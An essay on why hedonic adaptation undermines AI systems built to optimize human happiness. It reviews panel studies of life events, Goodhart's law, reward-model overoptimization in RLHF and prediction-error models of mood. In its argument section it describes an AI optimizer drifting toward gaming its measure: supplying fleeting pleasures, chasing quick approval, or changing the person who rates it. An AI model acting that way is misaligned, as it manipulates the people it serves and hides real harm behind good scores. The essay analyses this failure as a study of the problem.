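# Hedonic adaptation as an obstacle for AI systems that optimize human happiness

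## What it means for an AI system to optimize happiness

Hedonic adaptation is the tendency for the emotional effect of a lasting change in circumstances to fade. Someone who moves to a brighter, quieter flat usually enjoys it a lot in the first weeks and less a year later, though the flat has not changed. The distress caused by many losses also fades. Psychologists disagree about how completely these effects fade and which changes are exceptions, but few doubt that adaptation happens.

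Hedonic adaptation matters for artificial intelligence because people have begun to build, and more often propose, systems intended partly to improve their users' lives. Such a system has to estimate in advance how its actions will affect a person's happiness, and the person's initial reaction is the earliest evidence and the easiest to collect. If that reaction fades, evidence that was accurate for the first week will be misleading for the year.

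### An optimizer in three steps

Optimizing, in the technical sense, means searching a set of possible actions for the one that scores highest on some measure. Suppose a household AI assistant can send messages, make bookings and pay bills. It has a fixed monthly budget, and its only task is to make a woman named Ada happier. It can spend the money on rent for a better flat, a faster train to shorten her commute, or evenings with friends. It can also spend almost nothing and send her compliments every day.

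An optimizer gets from this list to a decision as follows:

1. It forecasts the effect of each action on Ada.
2. It scores each forecast with some measure of happiness.
3. It takes the action with the best score.

In symbols, the system picks the action *a* that maximizes E[*M* | *a*], the expected value of the measure *M* if it does *a*. All the difficulty is in forecasting and scoring, since the last step just picks the action with the highest score. Suppose the system forecasts that the flat will add one point on a ten-point scale for as long as Ada lives there, because a better flat added one point for other tenants in their first month. If the gain fades after that month, the flat's score will be too high, and the last step won't correct it. Someone also has to decide what period the score covers, because Ada's happiness over the next fortnight and her happiness over the next five years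 are different quantities.

An AI system can have happiness as its explicit goal. In 2002, Bill Hibbard proposed programming future superintelligent machines to maximize human happiness. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) recounts this proposal and the question of how the machine would measure its success. *Positive Alignment* (2026) sets a broader aim for AI development, human flourishing, and adds that flourishing is too multifaceted for developers to reduce to a single reward signal.

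Happiness can also be part of a system's objective without anyone having specified it. If a developer trains a system to produce whatever users approve of, the objective depends heavily on how users feel when they approve. Most of today's chatbots are trained this way. Training makes the kinds of response that scored well more likely, and the chatbots do not explicitly list possible actions and forecast the result of each one.

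### Three measures of happiness

The scoring step needs a number, and psychologists have several ways of getting one.

Experienced wellbeing is how good or bad a person feels from moment to moment, summed or averaged over time. In *Living, and thinking about it*, the psychologists Kahneman and Riis use a common estimate that a psychological moment lasts up to three seconds, which gives about 20,000 moments in a waking day and more than 500 million in a 70-year life. Nobody can record them all, so researchers sample them by using a phone or other hand-held device to prompt people at random times to report how they feel right then. In the New Zealand study *Daily time-use compositions of physical behaviours*, an app prompted each participant 21 times over a week, at a random time each morning, afternoon and evening.

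If *u*(*t*) is how good or bad Ada feels at time *t*, her experienced wellbeing from now until time *T* is the integral of *u*(*t*) from 0 to *T*, or that integral divided by *T* for an average. Kahneman and Riis list assumptions that this calculation requires, including that every moment has equal weight and that the order of the feelings makes no difference. The order of events can still matter because it can change the feelings themselves, as when someone eats a heavy lunch before a tennis match rather than after it. They also require that one person's reports be comparable with another's. An assistant that serves only Ada doesn't need this last assumption, but it does need a rating of 7 from her in June to mean the same as a 7 in January.

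Remembered wellbeing is how good or bad a person later judges a past episode to have been. Researchers measure it by asking afterwards, for example, how a holiday was. Kahneman and Riis point out that, unlike a report of present feeling, the answer requires the person to recall their feelings accurately and combine feelings spread over days into one judgment. People make errors at both steps. Remembered wellbeing is probably the easiest measure for an assistant to collect. If a user gives a star rating after each evening with friends, the rating measures remembered wellbeing, even if the designer labels it differently.

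Life satisfaction is a person's overall rating of their life, usually on a numbered scale. The standard wording, in the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), a guide for national statistics offices, is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Respondents answer on a scale from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"). According to the notes for interviewers, the answer should be a considered judgement rather than a report of current mood. By 2023, close to 90% of OECD countries collected life-satisfaction data in national household surveys, most of them every year, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025). A designer who wanted a happiness measure with a lot of existing data would very likely start with life satisfaction.

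Official surveys measure feelings more cheaply than phone prompts do, by asking how much of yesterday the person felt happy, worried, calm or sad, from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("all of the time"). The OECD advises against these questions in surveys of fewer than 2,000 people, because any one person's yesterday may have been unusual and only a large sample evens this out. Ada's assistant has only one person to ask, so it would have to ask her on many days to learn much, and she would presumably tire of the questions.

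These quantities tend to move together, but they don't have to. Kahneman and Riis hypothesize that a period of sleep deprivation directly affects how people feel and only indirectly affects how satisfied they say they are with life, while unemployment probably affects both. If they are right, a commute that gets Ada out of bed at half past five could worsen how she feels during the day more than it lowers her answer on the 0 to 10 scale.

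### What the measures are supposed to measure

The choice of a measure raises the older question of what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers usually sort the answers into three families, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes each one and its standard difficulties.

Hedonism is the view that wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's "experience machine", a device that would give people any experiences they liked for the rest of their lives. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how things feel.

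According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Derek Parfit's counterexample is a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning. The addict has a free and unlimited supply, so he can always satisfy the craving, but it is hard to see what good this does him. Many desire theorists respond by giving more weight to desires about one's life as a whole, or by counting only the desires a person would have if fully informed.

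According to objective list theories, some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for a person whether or not they bring pleasure or satisfy a desire. Critics find this elitist because it implies that something can be good for people who neither enjoy it nor want it.

The measures correspond only loosely to the theories. A hedonist cares about experienced wellbeing. Life satisfaction comes closer to measuring whether Ada has what she wants, but it is still her opinion, and she could be wrong about what she has. An objective list theorist would look instead at whether she has goods such as friends. Adaptation makes the choice of theory matter more. If Ada has stopped noticing her better flat, a hedonist may conclude that it no longer benefits her, while the other two theories allow that it still does.

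### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Whichever theory is right, the system cannot observe wellbeing itself. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) notes that no instrument exists for measuring pleasure, so researchers rely on proxies, such as people's own reports of it. For an AI system, a proxy is a measurable quantity that the system optimizes in place of what its designers care about. A good proxy has high construct validity, meaning that it closely tracks what it stands for, but more valid proxies are often less convenient to use. Gabriel and colleagues give the example of financial welfare, which is fairly easy to measure but often fails to translate into satisfaction with life.

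A proxy can be good for observing people but bad as a goal. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. For example, one of the OECD's survey questions is whether the respondent smiled or laughed a lot yesterday. This is a sensible survey question, since people who laugh more are on the whole in better spirits. But if Ada's assistant had the job of raising her answer, it could show her funny videos every night, which would cost much less than a new flat and probably raise the score more. Her answers would still be honest, but they would no longer be much of a guide to how her life was going.

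How bad this gets depends on the errors in the proxy. The proxy can be written as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the true goal and *ξ* is the error. Picking the options with the highest *M* selects for both high *G* and high *ξ*. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) works out which of the two dominates as selection becomes more extreme. If very large values are more common in *G* than in *ξ*, optimizing the proxy further continues to help. As very large errors become more common than very large values of *G*, further optimization first becomes useless and then harmful, because the top-ranked options stand out mainly for the size of their error. In Ada's case, the error includes the gap between what an action does for her in the first week and what it does for her in the end, which is widest for pleasures that start strong and fade fast.

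The strength of the optimizer also matters. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing an imperfect proxy will cause a catastrophe, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. The paper also proves a theorem it calls "Goldilocks' law": if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, there is some proxy of modest complexity that it can use to improve on the present state of affairs. The stakes are far lower in a household budget, but the same reasoning applies. An assistant choosing among four options with a mediocre measure may well do Ada some good. The danger grows when it can search through thousands of actions, including ones nobody thought to rule out.

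### Training on approval

The most widely used proxy today is human approval. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, typically rely on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare two responses to the same request and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from many comparisons to predict which responses people will like. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty that keeps the language model from changing too much. Goodhart's law applies here too. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimizing hard against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the quality of responses, as a better judge would rate it.

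For happiness, the bigger worry is that raters judge a response when they read it. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* that providers should offer an optional mode trained for long-term wellbeing, accept that immediate ratings work well when success is visible at once, as with code that runs. But when a chatbot gives advice about a marriage, the company that runs it rarely finds out whether the advice helped, and because people habituate, a lift in mood during the conversation may not lead to any lasting change. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) identifies the underlying assumption that what users prefer in the moment is a reliable guide to what will benefit them over time.

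### The argument

The case for regarding adaptation as an obstacle to AI systems that optimize happiness has four premises.

1. **Happiness adapts.** The effect of many lasting changes on a person's happiness fades, and it fades faster for some changes than for others.
2. **Its measures disagree.** Experienced wellbeing, remembered wellbeing and life satisfaction can rank the same actions differently.
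3. **Forecasts lean on early data.** What an AI system can learn about its effects on people comes mostly from the period soon after it acts.
4. **Optimization flows to whatever still moves the measure.** A system that searches for high scores will shift its effort away from actions whose measured effect has faded and toward actions that continue to raise the score, whether or not these leave the person better off.

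An AI system that optimizes human happiness will tend to drift from making lasting improvements in people's lives toward substitutes, such as supplying a stream of new pleasures, winning quick approval, or changing the person who gives the ratings.

The argument depends as much on the claim about early data as on the claim about adaptation. An assistant with reliable records of how thousands of tenants felt over ten years could forecast how quickly the pleasure of a better flat wears off, and allow for that before spending any of Ada's budget on the rent.

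## How far people adapt: the evidence on set points

Since 1984, Germany's Socio-Economic Panel has asked thousands of people every year how satisfied they are with their lives. Because the survey returns to the same respondents, researchers have been able to follow them through marriage, widowhood, unemployment and disability. Before these studies, many psychologists believed that people get used to almost anything. The studies suggest that people get used to some changes within a year or two, to others over most of a decade, and to a few hardly at all.

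### What counts as adaptation

Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, follow the psychologists Frederick and Loewenstein in defining hedonic adaptation as any process that weakens the long-term emotional impact of good or bad circumstances. This covers quite different processes. People can become less sensitive, as when someone who works in a bakery stops smelling the bread. They can also stay just as sensitive while their standard moves. Psychologists call this standard the adaptation level. It comes from recent experience, and things above it feel good while things below it feel bad. A removal man who has carried pianos all week finds a suitcase light, though he can still tell a heavy suitcase from a light one. The difference would matter a lot to Ada if she ever had to move back. The old flat wouldn't bother her much if she had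 become less sensitive to light and quiet, but it would feel worse than it did before she left if her standard had risen. Luhmann and Intelisano note that some psychologists count only the moving standard as adaptation.

People may also adapt because their attention moves elsewhere. *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* (Diener, Lucas and Scollon, 2006) describes theories in which a circumstance affects people for as long as it draws their attention. A new kitchen soon stops drawing attention, but people keep thinking for longer about events they cannot explain to themselves. This is plausible, but Diener and colleagues add that nobody had yet tested it rigorously.

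People's aspirations rise too. Replication Index (2026), a psychology website, describes life satisfaction as a comparison between the life someone has and the life they consider ideal. Gains don't add up over the years partly because the ideal keeps changing, such as when a new phone makes last year's look old. Luhmann and Intelisano give the example of someone who spends a pay rise on expensive restaurants and comes to find ordinary ones disappointing.

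The ideal also depends on what other people have. A salary can be higher than last year's and still feel bad if colleagues earn more. Comparison reduces the happiness from a gain over time only when people start comparing themselves with a different group, as when Ada moves to a better building and starts comparing her flat with her new neighbours'.

An annual survey can't separate these processes. If Ada's life satisfaction goes from 7 to 8 and back to 7, any of them could be responsible, and so could a change in what she means by 7.

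### The treadmill and the set point

The theory that people adapt to everything goes back to Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell, who in 1971 applied to happiness the idea of an adaptation level, the standard against which people judge new events. In their theory, good events feel good because they exceed this standard, but they also raise it, so the pleasure fades and the person returns to neutral. People can stay happy only by constantly finding new pleasures, a predicament Brickman and Campbell called the hedonic treadmill. According to Luhmann and Intelisano, the two even concluded that the happiest adults are those who had moderately unhappy childhoods, because almost everything afterwards exceeds their low standard. The theory also implies that no government policy can make a population lastingly happier.

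The level of happiness to which people return is usually called the set point, a name David Lykken and Auke Tellegen gave it in 1996. They thought it was largely inherited, and suggested that trying to be happier might be as futile as trying to be taller.

The set-point thesis has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that everyone returns fully to their own level of happiness, whatever happens to them. The weak version is that people tend to move back toward that level, by an amount that depends on the event and the person. Only the strong version implies that lasting gains are impossible, and one well-documented lasting change is enough to refute it. The weak version is much harder to refute, and it is of little use for forecasting until someone estimates those amounts.

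### Lottery winners and accident victims

A small 1978 study by Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman made the treadmill famous. It compared 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and 22 controls. The winners were not significantly happier than the controls. The accident victims were less happy than either group, but their average was above the midpoint of the scale, which the researchers considered higher than might be expected. Many psychologists took these results as evidence that people recover from almost anything and that good luck does not make them happier for long.

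The data don't support that reading. A comparison of 22 people with 22 others will more often than not miss a true difference smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations, so the winners could have been a good deal happier than the controls without the study detecting it. Diener and colleagues calculated from the published figures that the accident victims were about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the controls. Most psychologists would call that a large difference, yet the study became known for finding almost no loss of happiness.

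The study was also cross-sectional. The researchers questioned each group once, after the event, so they had no record of how happy anyone had been before. Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008), in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, point out that outgoing people may be more likely to do things that risk spinal injury. If the victims started out happier than average, their loss was larger than the comparison with the controls suggests.

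Diener and colleagues also object to comparing paralysed people's happiness with what outsiders would expect. If paralysed people are happier than outsiders would guess, the guess was wrong, but this does not show that they adapted. To find that out, a researcher has to know how they felt before the accident, or at least how similar people who had no accident feel.

### Following the same people for years

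The German panel meets that requirement because its interviewers were visiting people before the events happened. In *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness* (2003), Lucas, Clark and colleagues used 15 years of interviews with more than 24,000 people to study changes in marital status. On average, people who married became more satisfied around the wedding and then returned fairly quickly to their earlier level. Widowed people's satisfaction fell by much more than marriage had raised it, and took about eight years to recover almost completely.

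Diener and colleagues report that people differed almost as much in how their satisfaction changed after marriage as they had in how satisfied they were beforehand. Some were still above their old level many years later and others had declined lastingly, so the average changed little. Less satisfied people gained more from marrying, perhaps because the happiest already had plenty of company. The researchers had expected the happiest to gain most.

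In *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004), the same four researchers found that people reacted strongly to losing their jobs, then moved back toward their former level of satisfaction, but on average never quite reached it, even after they found work again. People who had been unemployed before reacted as badly as people who hadn't, which is difficult to explain if people simply get used to things.

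Disability has the most lasting effect. Lucas followed people in two national panels for an average of seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, and found very little adaptation. Those certified as 100% disabled ended up 1.20 standard deviations below their earlier satisfaction. If satisfaction followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would take someone from the middle of the population to roughly the bottom 12%. According to Replication Index, people born with a disability often report higher wellbeing than people who acquire one later, presumably because they formed their goals around it from the start, while people who become disabled later have to give up goals they already had.

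In 2008 Clark and his three colleagues returned to the German panel with a different method, using about 130,000 yearly interviews from 1984 to 2003. For each event they estimated separate effects for people in its first year, its second year and so on, up to five years or more, always comparing people with themselves at other times. The estimates for unemployment, for example, would all be about equally negative if people did not adapt at all, while the later ones would be indistinguishable from zero if people adapted completely.

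They found little adaptation among men who stayed unemployed, and some among women after four years, though few women in the sample were out of work that long. For marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child and being laid off, they could not reject the hypothesis that people adapt completely. Women's satisfaction rose around a birth, but by the time the child was two or three the effect was negative for both parents. The effect of a layoff disappeared within about a year, which fits the finding on unemployment if most of the harm comes from staying out of work.

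Studies disagree about how quickly people adapt to widowhood. Lucas and colleagues found a slow and incomplete recovery over eight years, whereas Clark and colleagues found that most of the effect was gone after two. The researchers and the survey were the same, so the difference presumably comes mostly from the method. Clark and colleagues also could not reject complete adaptation, but this is weaker evidence than showing it, especially with only 123 widowers and 377 widows. More recent work hasn't settled the disagreement, but Asselmann and Specht (2023) lean toward the faster estimate in *Dramatic effects but fast adaptation*, which used the German panel to study 989 people who had lost a partner and 276 who had lost a child.

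How quickly people seem to adapt to divorce depends heavily on which years are used as the baseline. Clark and colleagues found that men's satisfaction was already low four years before a divorce, and women's two years before. If the baseline includes these unhappy years, a quick return to it isn't surprising. Luhmann and Intelisano conclude from the panel literature that people adapt to divorce within a few years. However, *Repeated Bereavement Takes Its Toll on Subjective Well-Being* cites a meta-analysis in which the decline after divorce was sustained.

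The effect of marriage on satisfaction is hard to measure because satisfaction would have changed anyway. Luhmann and Intelisano describe a study by Yap, Anusic and Lucas, who matched people who married with similar people who stayed single. The married people returned to their old level of satisfaction, but the single people fell below theirs over the same years, so the married people remained more satisfied than they would otherwise have been. A forecaster who looked only at the married group would wrongly conclude that marriage does nothing for satisfaction in the long run.

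### Putting the studies together

Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues (2012), in *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events*, combined longitudinal evidence from 188 publications, covering 313 samples and 65,911 people. They looked at four family events (marriage, divorce, bereavement and childbirth) and four work events, including losing a job and finding a new one. For most events, the effects on life satisfaction were stronger and more consistent than the effects on people's feelings. Luhmann and colleagues could not explain the differences between events by how desirable people consider them, so a designer who ranked events by common sense, with weddings and babies at the top, would get the long-run effects wrong.

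Most of this evidence has two gaps that matter for forecasting. First, most of the panels recorded life satisfaction rather than daily feelings, so they are of little use to a designer who cares about experienced wellbeing. Second, the interviews took place only once a year. The meta-analysis found that wellbeing is especially variable in the first months after an event, and annual interviews largely miss those months. An AI assistant would have the opposite problem, because it would have a lot of data on Ada's first weeks in the flat and little on her fifth year.

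### Money that people didn't earn

Lotteries assign money at random, so with enough winners they provide a cleaner test than most life events, such as marriage or job loss, which researchers can't assign at random. The economists Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini studied 3,334 people who had entered draws in two Swedish lotteries between 1994 and 2011 and who answered a survey in the autumn of 2016. According to Stockholm University's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, just over 400 of them had won at least 1.5 million kronor, about $230,000 at 2011 exchange rates.

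The big winners were more satisfied with their lives than people who had won little or nothing, and the difference was still there ten years later. Most still had a significant part of the money, and many had cut their working hours. They were much more satisfied with their finances, but no more satisfied with their health or relationships.

When the survey asked the winners how happy they were, they scored only slightly higher, and the difference was not statistically significant. Lindqvist suggests that people answer a question about happiness by thinking of how they feel at the moment, while satisfaction is more about "having what you think you can demand of life". If he is right, an assistant that measures life satisfaction should value Ada's lottery win quite highly, while one that asks her how happy she is might detect almost no change. Either way, the Swedish study is much better evidence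 than the 1978 study of 22 winners, and it contradicts the strong thesis for life satisfaction.

### What twins can show

The best evidence for set points comes from twins. Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so if identical twins are more alike in happiness, genes probably play a part. Luhmann and Intelisano put the average heritability of wellbeing at 30 to 40%, which means that genetic differences account for that share of the variation between people. Estimates range from 0 to 35% for mood at a given moment and from 70 to 95% for long-term wellbeing. Lykken and Tellegen's figure of 80% covers only the stable part of happiness.

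Such estimates have technical problems. For example, the usual calculation assumes that parents pair up at random, but happy people tend to marry happy people. Even a correct figure of 80% wouldn't show that people return to a set point, because heritability concerns why people in a given population differ from one another, not how one person changes over time. Lykken and Tellegen themselves compare happiness with height, which is highly heritable. Yet people in many countries are several centimetres taller than their great-grandparents because they ate better as children.

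Repeated measurements show more directly that people have a characteristic level of happiness, but that it is much less stable than their personality. If everyone had a permanent set point, people's order from least to most satisfied would stay much the same. In the German panel, the correlation between people's life satisfaction scores is 0.51 over two years and 0.37 over eight. Luhmann and Intelisano cite a meta-analysis in which stable influences accounted for 52% of the variation in life satisfaction and 83% of the variation in personality.

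### The revised theory

Diener and colleagues proposed five changes to the treadmill theory in 2006, and most later work starts from them.

1. **The set point is above neutral.** In one large international survey, 80% of respondents said they were very or quite happy.
2. **It differs between people**, partly because of inherited temperament.
3. **There are several set points.** In an Australian panel, older people had fewer pleasant feelings and fewer unpleasant ones than younger people, but were more satisfied with work and home. No single level of happiness fits that pattern.
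4. **Set points can move.** Over 17 years of the German panel, 24% of people had a significantly different average in the last five years than in the first five. For 9% the change was about two standard deviations or more.
5. **People adapt to different degrees**, even to the same event.

The fourth change refutes the strong thesis. Diener and colleagues thought it the most important, but they still regarded adaptation as a powerful force. Most people in the German panel did not change significantly over those 17 years, though many must have married, moved house or changed jobs. Lucas's summary, in the Association for Psychological Science's *New Study Reports on the State of Human Happiness*, is that "adaptation is not inevitable".

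A theory with this many adjustable parts can fit almost any result, because we can say that anyone who doesn't return to their old set point has a new one. It summarizes the data better than it predicts how Ada will feel about an event that nobody has studied.

### Panel studies of 2025 and 2026

Newer studies mostly fit the weak thesis and help explain why recovery varies. *Mapping Life Satisfaction Over the First Years of Cohabitation Among Former Singles* (2025) covers people in Germany and the UK who had lived alone and moved in with a partner. Their life satisfaction rose by up to 0.48 standard deviations in the year of the move. It then fell slightly but stayed above its earlier level, although the evidence was no longer clear by the third year. This looks like the beginning of the curve for marriage, but the study was too short to show whether the later years also match.

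*Selective re-partnering* (2025) follows mothers in the same two countries after a separation. Their satisfaction fell and then recovered, and in Germany it recovered faster among those who found a new partner. So some of the apparent adaptation in the averages must come from people improving their situation. A mother who has found a new partner hasn't necessarily adapted to being alone, and a forecast for someone who can't find one should be more pessimistic.

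*Buffering Effects of Physical Activity on Negative Life Events–Life Satisfaction Dynamics* (2026) separates events outside a person's control from events that depend partly on the person, such as divorce or losing a job. After uncontrollable events, satisfaction tends to recover gradually. The evidence for this includes *Buffering effects of volunteering on the link between negative life events* (Groß and Haffa, 2026), which analysed panels of 30,693 Australians and 60,701 Germans. Events that depend partly on the person may lower satisfaction for longer. But the influence probably runs both ways, because low satisfaction also makes later job losses and break-ups more likely. Some people who seem never to recover from a divorce may be dealing with further troubles that came after it.

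The pandemic was a rare bad event that affected everyone at once. *Stability and change in life satisfaction in Japan* (2025) reports that average life satisfaction was the same in March 2021 and February 2022 as before the outbreak, with large differences between individuals. People may have adapted within the first year. The study didn't measure satisfaction in the first months, so it's also possible that the average never fell much.

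### The Easterlin paradox

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported that richer people are usually happier than poorer people in the same country, yet a country does not become happier as it grows richer. In the United States, happiness has been flat or slightly down over about seven decades in which real incomes more than tripled. Adaptation is one explanation, and *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* (2026) gives the usual account, that people get used to higher incomes and come to want more. Comparison with others explains the pattern equally well, since nobody gets ahead of the neighbours when everyone's income rises together. The pattern itself is also disputed. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers argued in 2008 that happiness does rise with national income, and that Japan's apparently flat trend came from changes in the survey's wording. Easterlin replied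 that his critics were measuring the effects of booms and recessions rather than the long-run trend. Luhmann and Intelisano note that flat trends come mainly from stable countries, while happiness has moved both up and down in countries that went through upheaval, such as Russia and Greece. Because the pattern has so many possible explanations, it adds little to what the panels show about individuals.

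### Which changes fade

The table gives average effects on life satisfaction, except where it mentions feelings.

| Change | How far people adapt | How sure this is |
|---|---|---|
| Being laid off, apart from any long unemployment | Quickly, within about a year | Moderately sure; it rests mainly on one panel |
| Marriage | Quickly, within about two years | Sure that satisfaction returns to its old level; less sure that the benefit ends, since similar single people decline |
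| Birth of a child | Quickly; the early gain is gone within two or three years | Fairly sure for satisfaction; feelings may follow a different course |
| Moving in with a partner | Partly, over the first three years | Unsure; the follow-up is short |
| Divorce | Within a few years, or not fully | Unsure; studies disagree, and the decline starts before the divorce |
| Death of a partner | Slowly, over two to eight years | Sure that most of the loss fades; unsure whether all of it does |
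| Large lottery win | Hardly at all in ten years | Fairly sure for satisfaction, because chance picks the winners; unclear for happiness |
| Unemployment | Hardly at all while it lasts, and not fully afterwards | Sure for men; less so for women after four years |
| Severe disability acquired in adulthood | Hardly at all in seven years | Fairly sure; two national panels agree |

Happiness adapts only in the weak sense that people adjust to different events at different speeds, and to some hardly at all. The argument needs this weak form, because if every effect faded to nothing at the same speed, first reactions to two changes would still rank them correctly. When the speeds differ, the ranking can reverse. Of the six events that Clark and colleagues studied, widowhood had the largest effect when it happened. Five years later they could find no remaining loss from widowhood, while men who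 were still unemployed were nearly as dissatisfied as in their first year without work. A system that learned from first-year data would wrongly rank widowhood as worse than continuing unemployment in the long run.

The evidence for the premise is weaker for the choices Ada's assistant faces. The panel studies cover weddings, deaths and lost jobs, and we can only guess how far their results apply to a faster train or a regular evening with friends. Even a reliable average would be of limited use, because some people became permanently happier after marriage and others permanently less happy, and an assistant would have to work out which kind of person Ada is.

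## Why happiness adapts, and the arithmetic an optimizer faces

A number of psychologists and computer scientists think that momentary happiness helps people learn. On this view, people feel good when things go better than they expected and bad when things go worse, and the feeling fades because their expectations catch up. Adaptation would look like a fault if happiness were instead a running total of the good things in someone's life, so that a good flat, a good job and good friends kept them happier for as long as they lasted.

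The central quantity in this view is the prediction error, the difference between what someone received and what they expected. If Ada expects a £10 refund and gets £12, the prediction error is +£2. Next time she will expect something closer to £12. Once she expects £12 and gets it, the error is zero and her expectation stays the same.

### Gambling for small sums

The best-known evidence comes from Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*. In their main experiment, 26 people each made 150 choices between a sure amount of money and a gamble while in a brain scanner. After every two or three choices, they rated how happy they were at that moment, with ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 100. They started with £20 and finished with £28.51 on average. Their happiness fell from 60 to 54, a change small enough to be chance.

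The researchers fitted this equation to each person's ratings:

happiness(*t*) = *w*₀ + Σ *γ*^(*t*−*j*) · (*w*₁·CR*ⱼ* + *w*₂·EV*ⱼ* + *w*₃·RPE*ⱼ*)

The sum runs over all choices *j* up to the present one. CR is the sure amount, if the person chose it. EV is the gamble's average payoff, if they chose the gamble, and RPE is the prediction error when they saw the result. The forgetting factor *γ* averaged 0.61, so £1 won five choices ago had about 8% of the effect of £1 won just now. All three weights were positive, and prediction errors counted for more than expected payoffs. The equation accounted for about 47% of the variation in the average participant's ratings.

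A prediction error includes the reward itself, so a person who simply enjoyed winning would also seem to respond to prediction errors. The researchers therefore ran a version in which about half of the gambles ended without showing the result. When people saw the outcome, their happiness increased with the size of the reward and decreased with how much they had expected, as it should if prediction errors matter.

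The pattern reappeared among 18,420 people who played a short version on their phones. In *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021), Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues mostly confirmed it with 50 new participants and a preregistered analysis plan. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* (2026) found that prediction errors again outweighed expected payoffs in several gambling datasets.

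The phone data barely distinguish the theory from simpler ones. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, reanalysed data from 17,658 of the players. The equation's predictions had an average correlation of 0.60 with people's ratings, while a model in which happiness just follows recent winnings had a correlation of 0.59. The average payoff in the game was close to zero, so winnings and prediction errors were nearly the same.

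Second, the experiment shows that happiness isn't a running total, but it doesn't show that people get used to a steady income. If the equation includes the same sure payment at every choice, happiness stays above *w*₀ for as long as the payments continue, by about 2.6 times the effect of a single payment. The participants' happiness may have stayed flat while their money grew only because they forgot old winnings. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that people would also adjust their expectations to a lasting change in the rate of reward, which would produce the hedonic treadmill. They couldn't test this because the rate in their game never changed.

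Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, tested the link with learning more directly. They had 75 people bet repeatedly on one of two racing cars. The screen showed the prize for each car, and the computer set the prizes at random, so only wins and losses helped people predict future races. People's happiness followed their surprise at winning or losing more closely than their surprise at the amount of money, which is hard to explain if happiness measures gains. The match with learning was still loose. When the better car changed every 20 races, people relied more on recent results to choose a car, but recent results did not matter more for their happiness.

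Rewards other than money also affect happiness. In *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward*, people's happiness depended partly on performing a skilled task well, even though doing so earned them nothing extra. The same kind of signal may operate over longer periods. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* treats mood as the accumulated effect of unexpected outcomes, so a good mood would be a sign that things in general are improving.

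### Agents that learned faster and were less happy

None of this explains why a learner would be better off with feelings that fade. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, looked for an answer with simulated agents that learn by trial and error. They distinguish the objective reward, which is what the designer (or evolution) wants the agent to collect, from the subjective reward, which is the number the agent actually learns from:

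subjective reward = *w*₁·*r* + *w*₂·(*r* − *Q*) + *w*₃·(*r* − *ρ*)

*r* is the objective reward the agent has just received, *Q* is its current estimate of how good that action is in that situation, and *ρ* is an aspiration level set by the designer. The second term produces habituation, because *Q* rises as the agent learns that an action brings reward. The third compares every reward with a standard that stays fixed unless the designer changes it. Dubey and colleagues use the subjective reward as a stand-in for the agent's happiness, and admit that this is a very simple definition.

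Most of the agents lived on a grid with walls, a square with food (worth +1), poisonous squares (−1) and sinkholes that were hard to leave. The researchers tried 1,330 combinations of weights, along with many aspiration levels, in 100 versions of each environment. They scored each agent only on the objective reward it collected over its lifetime, not on its happiness. The table gives the average score of the best agent of each type.

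| Environment | Objective reward only | Expectations only | Comparison only | Expectations and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid; the agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Small grid; the agent lands on a random square after eating | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Small grid; the food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| Large grid; the agent lands on a random square after eating | very low | very low | 103 | 130 |

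A row of four squares shows why comparison helps. The agent starts on square 1, the food is on square 4, and the agent initially values every square at zero. An ordinary agent gets 0 on squares 1 and 2, so it has no reason to go forward rather than back, and it finds the food by wandering. An agent with an aspiration level of 0.95 gets −0.95 on square 1, which makes that square look worse than the ones it hasn't tried. It moves on to square 2, gets −0.95 again, and soon reaches the food.

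Dissatisfaction also helps when the food moves. An ordinary agent that has been eating on square 4 for a long time values the square at about 100, counting future meals. When the food disappears, the agent's rewards there drop to zero, but its estimate takes many steps to fall, so it stays. With an aspiration level, the value settles at about 5, and with expectations as well, it settles at about 1, so these agents soon look elsewhere. If Ada's delight in her flat never faded, she might be somewhat like the agent that stays on an empty square because it used to have food.

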